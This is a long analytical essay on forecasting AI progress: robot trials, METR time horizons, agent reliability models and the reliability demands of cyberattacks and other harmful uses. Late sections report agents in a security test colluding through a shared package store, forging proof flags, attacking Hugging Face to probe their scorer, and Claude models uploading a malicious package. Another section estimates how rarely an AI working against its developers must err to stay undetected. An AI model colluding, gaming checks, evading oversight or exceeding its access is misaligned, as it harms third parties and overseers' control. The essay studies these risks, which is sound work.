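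The view that **tests were easier than the job** fits chess, Go, decompilation and verification, because in those cases the test is the job. It also fits radiology and the early optimism about translation. Driving is a poor fit, since cars were tested on real roads. So is the Olympiad, because research results followed within about a year. The gap between test and job was smaller than it looked in July 2025, when a sceptic could reasonably have objected that contest problems, unlike research problems, have short, known solutions.

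A **missing method** explains the progress in Go, protein structure prediction, speech and translation, which all improved abruptly after a change of technique. Chess is the clearest counterexample, because programmers had the basic search method by the late 1950s, and the experts who thought something else was missing predicted dates that were too late. The explanation is also little help in predicting which fields lack a method, so its successes are weaker evidence for it than their number suggests.

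**Deployment thresholds** fit radiology best. They also fit the fast rows, but only because those milestones required almost no adoption. They can't explain why Go took longer than chess, or why machines got good at each game when they did.

**Faulty forecasting** explains the errors in the dates very well if the fault is judging machines as if they were people. Folding a shirt is easy for a person and proving a theorem is hard, so someone who ranked tasks by human difficulty would expect robots to do the laundry long before AI did research mathematics, as the researchers did. This version doesn't explain why laundry is hard for machines. Faulty forecasting is a poor explanation if it means that people always promise too much, because forecasts in the tournament and the 2016 survey were too pessimistic about mathematics, although the survey was too optimistic about laundry.

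None of the five explanations fits every row. Rare errors and missing methods together come closest. The availability of methods mostly determines when progress starts, and the need for reliability determines how long the final stage takes.

### Robots, where the answer isn't in yet

Robots offer a fairer test because the outcome hasn't happened yet, so nobody can choose the features to fit it. Current results are very uneven. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and kept the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting.

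GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the next best model in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did worse at chores. In 90 attempts, all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

Factory work looks closer. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could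 plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. At exactly 96%, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets a day would get 40 wrong.

General models also seem to have particular trouble with touch and grip. In another simulated test, described in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading models did better than specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse at jobs like opening doors and pouring. One recognised a cooking pot but couldn't lift it properly until somebody told it to use the handles. Some demonstrations are still impressive. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra directed a humanoid that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any training for it. Like Karpathy's perfect ride in 2014, this shows that the robot can do the task but gives very little evidence of how often it would succeed.

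虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that many in the industry expect 2027 to be decisive for robots controlled by general-purpose models, and that OpenAI has promised a humanoid demonstration. It also lists slow responses, running costs and imprecise movement as unsolved problems.

On the five features, sorting brackets scores about 3. The work is easy to check, the bins are nearly always the same, and errors do only limited harm. However, every bracket counts, and the factory has to rearrange some work. Household chores score about 1, because homes vary without limit and a failure can mean a broken plate or a hurt child. The table suggests that factories will get useful robots well before homes do, with the bracket-sorting robot falling between the fast group and the slow one.

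The explanations make different predictions for the end of 2028:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare errors | Failures with brackets fall about tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%. Robots in homes improve too, but keep meeting new problems | Robots become as reliable in homes as in factories within a year of first managing the chores |
| Easy tests | Simulated chores pass 90%, while the same robots succeed less than half the time in ordinary homes | Similar success rates in simulation and in ordinary homes |
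| Missing method | Dishes and laundry stay close to zero and then improve together, abruptly | Slow, even progress on each chore separately |
| Thresholds | Robots can do the work reliably, but few factories or households use them because of cost and supervision | Rapid adoption while robots still cost more than the labour they save |
| Faulty forecasts | Companies' dates for 2027 slip, while forecasters with nothing to sell are about right | Both groups miss by similar amounts |

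The bracket figure is based on the assumption of one more nine of reliability every two years, roughly the pace in driving after 2014. The thresholds row requires separate measurements of cost and checking time.

One trial could separate several of these explanations. It would put the best available robot in 100 homes that its makers had never seen and have it load the dishwasher and the washing machine every day for a month, without remote help. Suppose the trial took place in late 2028 and simulated success was already above 90%. If the robots completed fewer than half of the jobs, easy tests would best explain the remaining delay. If they completed 95% and nearly every failure was different from the last, the result would favour rare errors. If they completed 99.9% but hardly any households wanted one at the going price, the obstacle would be the threshold. If simulated success were instead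 still near zero, the delay would probably be due to a missing method.

Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. If they arrive then, the researchers' 2016 forecast for laundry will have been about five years too early, a small error by the standards of this subject. The order would still be surprising, since AI would have proved the Riemann hypothesis before it could fold laundry at that speed.

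## Whether software agents gain reliability as slowly as cars did

Karpathy expects software agents to improve about as slowly as self-driving cars did. An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as editing files and running programs. In October 2025 he told Patel that it would be about a decade before a company could use an agent like an employee or an intern. One reason he gave was that agents can't retain what they learn on the job.

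A common reply is that reliability improves with general ability. A model that can solve very hard problems should also make fewer mistakes on easy ones, so agents might not need the years of separate work on rare failures that cars have needed.

### One year into the decade

Agents have already done some work that few people would give an intern. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising. This kind of task suits agents because the old program shows what the new one has to do, so running the same tests on both will expose many of the mistakes.

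Agents do much worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verdicts are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that agents are improving at this kind of work from a low level.

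Karpathy's forecast has nine years left, so it is too early to judge. Researchers can already measure how fast agents are becoming reliable, and most of the evidence comes from METR.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

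1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, that would be two hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
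4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%, which is always a shorter task.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task. Agents usually finish several times faster, so it doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours. The person is a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

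| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Not reported |

The first four rows come from the larger set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. The figure for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought that forecast was much too low.

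The last row reflects *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure of a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's January figures put the doubling time at 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023 and 2.9 months (89 days) for models since 2024. Going from 3.5 minutes to 40 hours takes a little over nine doublings. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4, which means one doubling about every four and a half months.

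The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The November update added much longer tasks, so the warning may no longer fully apply, but the longest horizons probably still have very wide margins of error.

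Choices in the analysis also affect the measured time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

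### If the chance of failure stays constant

A 50% horizon is a poor measure of reliability by itself, since hardly anyone would use an agent that fails half the time. To estimate how long a task the agent can complete with a 99% success rate, a forecaster needs to know how that rate falls as tasks get longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed the simplest possible rule. It assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of a task is the same however far the agent has got. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work. If Tuesday's is equally risky, its chance of getting through both days is 25%, and for three days it is 12.5%. Each additional T hours halves the chance, where T is the 50% horizon. On a task of length t, therefore,

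success = 2^(−t/T)

The longest task an agent can do with probability p follows from turning the formula round:

t = T × log₂(1/p)

An agent with T = 16 hours can do two days' work half the time. Its 90% horizon is 16 × 0.152 hours, or about 2 hours 26 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 16 × 0.0145 hours, or about 14 minutes.

The formula also gives the time an agent needs to gain a nine on the same task. The 90% horizon is 10.5 times the 99% horizon, so an agent that now succeeds at a task 90% of the time will succeed 99% of the time once T has grown 10.5-fold. That takes 3.4 doublings, or about 15 months at 4.3 months each. The next nine takes almost exactly as long, because the failure rate on tasks much shorter than T is roughly 0.7 × t/T, so every tenfold rise in T cuts it tenfold.

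If T grows exponentially at a steady rate, each additional nine of reliability therefore takes the same amount of time, as Karpathy noticed in cars. The formula doesn't include rare situations, so a forecaster can't conclude from nines arriving at regular intervals that rare errors are the cause.

Ord used METR's original doubling time of seven months, which gives about two years per nine of reliability. Karpathy's team at Tesla took a similar 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine.

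### If most failures come early

The constant rate turned out to be wrong, or at least too simple. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If the shape parameter k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

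Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and described the models' values as clustering around 0.6. METR's earlier results imply a similar value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a shape of 0.7.

A falling hazard rate is good news for long tasks and bad news for short ones. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant rate succeeds once in a thousand attempts, while one with a shape of 0.6 succeeds about 6% of the time. But the second agent must also do more of its failing on short tasks, which pushes high reliability further away. With T at 16 hours and doubling every 4.3 months, the results are:

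| Shape | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings from 90% to 99% | Time for that nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 2 hours 26 minutes | 14 minutes | 3.4 | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 2 hours | 9 minutes | 3.8 | 16 months |
| 0.7 | 65 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 4.8 | 21 months |
| 0.6 | 42 minutes | 50 seconds | 5.7 | 24 months |

At a shape of 0.6, the correction cancels the benefit of faster doubling, so each additional nine of reliability again takes two years. On tasks like METR's, agents therefore seem to gain nines about as fast as Tesla's cars, or somewhat faster.

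The 99% column is much less certain than it looks. METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, with each doing better on seven models, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. The curves agree in the middle but diverge at the ends, where METR has little data.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If so, an agent will have nearly the same success rate across that range. When that rate is close to 99%, a tiny change could move the 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

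A falling failure rate also does not show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance that an agent fails each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. In the first hour, about 26% of runs fail. By the sixth hour, nearly all the hard runs have ended, and fewer than 3% of the remaining runs fail in that hour, even though no individual run has become less likely to fail. Ord had pointed out this possibility in the original essay, and METR's data fit it fairly well. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

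A more ambitious reading is that the shape measures an ability agents lack. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues that people become less likely to fail as a task goes on because they learn from its early stages, while an agent only accumulates a record of what it has done. This is close to Karpathy's complaint that agents can't learn on the job. Hamilton found no sign that larger models have a more human shape, which is consistent with the argument, though he warns that the data are limited. If the argument is right, high reliability on long tasks may require a new method.

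The same post shows why growth in T can matter more than the shape. It assumed a shape of 0.7, a horizon of five hours and a doubling every seven months, and concluded that agents wouldn't have an even chance of completing a month's work until January 2029. Those assumptions put the working-week horizon in late 2027, about a year later than METR's update did.

### A study that found little progress

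In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion than these curves suggest. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

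Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were. They calculated twelve metrics from the results:

| Dimension | Metrics | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Still low for outcomes. Agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
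| Robustness | Coping with failed tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with failures and formats, but many were still sensitive to wording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and a score combining both | Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how severe the violations were | The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

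A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it fails.

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

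Part of the contrast with METR comes from the definition of consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If a new version succeeds 80% of the time, its score falls to 0.36, although every user would prefer it. At 90% the score is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition to measure reliability separately from ability. As a result, the consistency score can stay flat while failures fall sharply, if agents begin to usually succeed at tasks they used to always fail.

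The definition can't explain everything the team found, since sensitivity to wording and poor discrimination are real weaknesses. Poor discrimination leaves users unsure which results to check. The evidence is also limited because the team used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) for each set of tasks, and they acknowledge that another might give quite different results.

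### CORE-Bench, where ability and reliability rose together

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports a different pattern. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper, and the agent has to run the code and answer questions about the results. The researchers corrected the hardest version of the benchmark after finding 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. On the new version's 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each failed one task, scoring 97.4%.

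They then ran five OpenAI agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each. The agent with the highest average accuracy was also the most consistent, both in its outcomes and in how much computing it used.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. All five agents had scored at least 84.6% on these tasks, and above 50% the formula gives higher consistency as the success rate rises. On harder tasks, where agents often start with a success rate of zero, the same improvement can lower consistency. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote both papers, so the results don't come from rival groups.

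The CORE-Bench results do support one concern from the earlier study. The five agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%, and none was better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures. Their confidence tracked the number of error messages they had met, which was unrelated to whether they succeeded. An employer with 100 results from such an agent would have to check all of them to find the seven failures.

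The score also depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 51.3% with another at the same setting. A forecast of agents' reliability therefore has to account for the software around the model, which engineers can improve without any training.

Agents can save time long before they are reliable enough to work alone. In a small randomised experiment with 20 real papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people with an agent's help reproduced the results in less than half the time. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unsupervised worker. Karpathy's forecast was about agents closer to unsupervised workers, so the wide use of coding assistants in 2026 doesn't refute it.

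### What METR expects at higher reliability

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days in the original paper, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

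That expectation is consistent with Karpathy's march of nines. Every horizon in the Weibull table doubles every 4.3 months, including the one that starts at 50 seconds. METR and Karpathy could agree that each nine takes the same amount of time but disagree about how long that is and how many nines a job needs.

One result suggests the 80% horizon may be falling behind the 50% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 14. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, a year earlier, the ratio was about 4. If the ratio keeps growing, high reliability will come later than METR expects. But a single ratio is weak evidence, since the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 could be anywhere between 5 and 66 hours. Ord was also puzzled to find that Opus 4.5 had an ordinary shape despite a similar gap.

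### From test tasks to paid work

The larger uncertainty is whether METR's tasks resemble a job. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores from another index to get the METR figures, but only an enormous conversion error would eliminate the gap.

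A 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings. At 4.3 months each, that would put real work about 22 months behind the tests. The table shows what this does to the date at which an agent completes a task 99% of the time, starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026:

| Task | Shape | On METR's kind of task | On real work, 22 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | Early 2027 | Early 2029 |
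| One hour | 0.6 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Eight hours | 1 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Eight hours | 0.6 | Late 2029 | Mid-2031 |

All of these dates fall well before Karpathy's decade ends in 2035. But they require the trend to last, and for the late 2029 date, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 9,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

They also assume that agents improve at real work as fast as they do on tests. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the charts imply. If the horizon doubles half as fast, every 8.6 months, the bottom right entry in the table moves from 2031 to early 2036, and Karpathy's forecast would be almost exactly right. Four months of data from one company can't establish that rate, but the disagreement about agents depends more on the doubling time than on the shape of the Weibull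 curve.

Training methods are a plausible reason for slower progress. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that work. This is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when nobody will know for months whether a decision was good. If so, the difference between tests and jobs would explain more of the remaining delay than rare errors do.

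### Ten thousand runs of short tasks

A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would collect 1,000 tasks from ordinary paid work, each taking a person about 15 minutes, and have people confirm that every task is clear and possible. An agent would attempt each task ten times, and people would judge the results.

For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts about 43 failures in 10,000 runs. A shape parameter of 0.7 predicts about 197, and 0.6 predicts about 325. Checking the tasks in advance matters because if 1% of them were impossible, they would add 100 failures even for a perfect agent. Several hundred more failures than any of these curves predicts would suggest that METR's horizons overstate how well agents do ordinary work.

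Under the forum post's assumptions, an agent's computing costs $17.60 per hour of equivalent human work. Reviewing each hour of that work costs another $30 if a reviewer paid $150 an hour needs 12 minutes. The 10,000 runs replace 2,500 hours of human work, so the experiment would cost roughly $119,000, plus the cost of preparing the tasks.

Repeating it with later models in the same scaffold would show the trend. When the 50% horizon doubles, failures should halve if the hazard rate is constant, and fall by about a third if the shape parameter is 0.6. If they hardly fall at all, improvements in general ability aren't making agents more reliable, and agents will need separate work on reliability, as cars did.

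The ten attempts at each task would also help identify why an agent fails. An agent that fails the same 30 tasks all ten times lacks some particular ability. If the 300 failures are scattered across nearly 300 tasks that the agent usually completes, it has the problem that Koopman described in cars.

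## Whether harmful uses need the same reliability

Somebody using an agent to break into computers might be content with 300 successes in 10,000 runs, or even one, while an employer using the same agent would worry about 300 failures.

Many of the delays in self-driving cars, translation and radiology come from requirements that criminals don't share. Waymo has to avoid nearly every serious crash, and a hospital has to settle who is liable for a missed cancer. A criminal ignores liability, can try again after a failure and leaves victims to bear the harm from errors, so a less reliable system can still be worth using. If this argument is right, a harmful use could arrive years before the matching legitimate product, and the product's release would come too late to serve as a warning.

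### One success in many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The same arithmetic, with success and failure swapped, explains why it takes about 300 runs without a failure to rule out that a system is only 99% reliable.

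By a rough calculation, an attacker who can make 300 attempts at a task could start using an AI agent years before an employer who needs 99% reliability, provided the attempts are independent. Under Ord's constant-rate formula, an agent's success rate on a task rises from 1% to 99% when its 50% time horizon grows about 460-fold. At one doubling every 4.3 months, that takes a little over three years, or more than five if the Weibull shape parameter is 0.6.

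### When more attempts don't help

Repeated attempts at a task often aren't independent, so an agent's average success rate doesn't determine how many tasks it can complete by retrying. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts at 1,000 tasks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts at each task would complete about 950 of them. If the agent always succeeds at ten tasks and always fails at the other 990, 300 attempts would complete the same ten tasks as a single attempt.

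Real agents are somewhere between the two. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon. It always failed at another third and always succeeded at the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, one attempt succeeds half the time overall, and ten attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. If that were true of every task, ten attempts would give a 99.9% chance.

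METR's six attempts at each task are too few to distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one, though. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all six 94% of the time. Agents might therefore complete some of the tasks they "always" fail if given a few hundred attempts, but six runs can't show how many.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they need a particular victim. A thief who will rob any company can move on to the next one, so if 1% of companies are vulnerable, trying 300 gives the thief 300 nearly independent chances to find one. A spy who wants one particular network has to keep attacking the same defences, so the thousandth attempt may be as hopeless as the first.

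Failures can also get the attacker caught. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a probability q of ending the campaign because the police arrive or the target repairs the weakness. Even with unlimited time and money, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
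| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |

Detection therefore matters about as much as the attacker's skill. Doubling q does almost the same damage to the attacker's prospects as halving p.

Cost also limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the first success takes 100 attempts on average. At the forum post's assumed cost of $17.60 in computing per hour of human-equivalent work, 100 attempts at an eight-hour job cost about $14,000. A gang that extorts large companies could easily afford that, but it is too much for most petty fraud.

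### Four kinds of danger

The five features that separated fast capabilities from slow ones can be applied to dangers as well, with "yes" counting 1 and "partly" ½ as before:

| Danger | Success is cheap to check | Failed attempts cost little | Inputs are bounded | The best result counts, not the worst | Nobody else must change | Total | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
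| Cyberattack | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4 | The best attempt |
| Biological weapons | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | 1½ | The best attempt, if every step of it works |
| Mass persuasion | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | 1½ | The average attempt |
| An AI system acting against its developers over a long period | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | 1½ | The worst attempt |

Cyberattack scores about as well as Olympiad mathematics, and the other three score the same as speech recognition. The entries are judgments, so a half-point difference isn't meaningful. A low total only suggests a long gap between the first alarming demonstration and a dependable ability, and the harm would be no smaller if it came.

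**Biological weapons** only partly fit the repeated-attempts argument. A single success could be catastrophic, even after many failures. But each attempt is a long physical project, and a project with ten steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 35% of the time. Failures take months, use up supplies, may hurt the people involved and can attract attention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted seven kinds of harmful activity, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026, and shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought that appropriate. This deters only people who use a monitored service, since no company monitors a model running on the attacker's own computer. Measuring how much AI advice helps with the physical work requires laboratory trials.

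**An AI system working against its developers** for months would need something like a car's reliability. If it had to take 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% risk of discovery, it would have a 37% chance of going undetected. To raise that chance to 95%, the risk per action would have to be about 1 in 20,000, which is more than four nines of reliability. This is a reason to expect such a danger later than a quick cyberattack, but only if the developers read the logs and would respond to what they saw, since otherwise a clumsy system could last as long as a careful one.

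A single reckless act needs less reliability, because it can do its damage before anyone responds. Most of the incidents of 2026 were of this kind.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

Attackers have an advantage that has little to do with the quality of their AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender often can't tell whether a measure has helped. A failed attack usually has no further consequences, but a mistaken defensive action, such as a bad firewall rule, can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

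This is close to a controlled comparison, because attackers and defenders can use the same models on the same networks and differ mainly in how much a failure harms them. Chismon expected attacks to grow faster than automated defence, and attacks did grow over the next two months.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. By late September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through a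 break-in. Developers had designed these frameworks for companies testing their own defences.

The NCSC said these frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC had earlier predicted that most threat groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models by 2027, and this happened within that period.

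The same statement also supports the sceptics. None of the weaknesses was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what the agency had seen. The attacks were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. The phrase "marked rise" also doesn't show how large the increase was. The agents mainly made it easier to try every possible way in, and under the repeated-attempts formula, more attempts mean a higher chance that at least one succeeds. They can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

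A week later the NCSC's tone had changed, and it described "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute has built for practising attacks, although its builders hadn't planted any flaws. The attacks reported in November relied on familiar weaknesses, so the most capable models can probably already do more than criminals have been doing with cheap ones.

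### Agents that didn't fail independently

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account, and it shows that dependence between attempts can both raise and lower the chance of success.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the flaw couldn't be exploited. The repeated-attempts formula gives a zero chance of success on such a task, however many agents try.

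The agents were also meant to be isolated from one another, but they installed software from a shared store, and one of them found a way to leave messages there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined the exchange. Roughly 1,200 eventually took part and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked their own scores to gather information for the others.

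The agents soon stopped trying to solve the impossible tasks and looked for a way around them. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. "Always fails" correctly described their ability to solve the tasks as intended, but it was irrelevant to this workaround. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, so 1,200 communicating agents were more dangerous than 1,200 independent ones.

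But the agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. As far as METR understands, OpenAI ran no such check. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents thus spent days trying to get around a check that apparently didn't exist, and adding more agents with the same belief wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

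In September, Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security exercises. Each prompt had said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public store from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and login details leaked by just one of them were enough to open a real security company's database.

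### Persuasion in 2026

The total effect of mass persuasion depends on how many people it reaches and how much it sways them on average, so converting one person in a million would almost never change the result of an election.

AI is now very good at the conversation itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first two, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The shifts are relative to a chat about something neutral:

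| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
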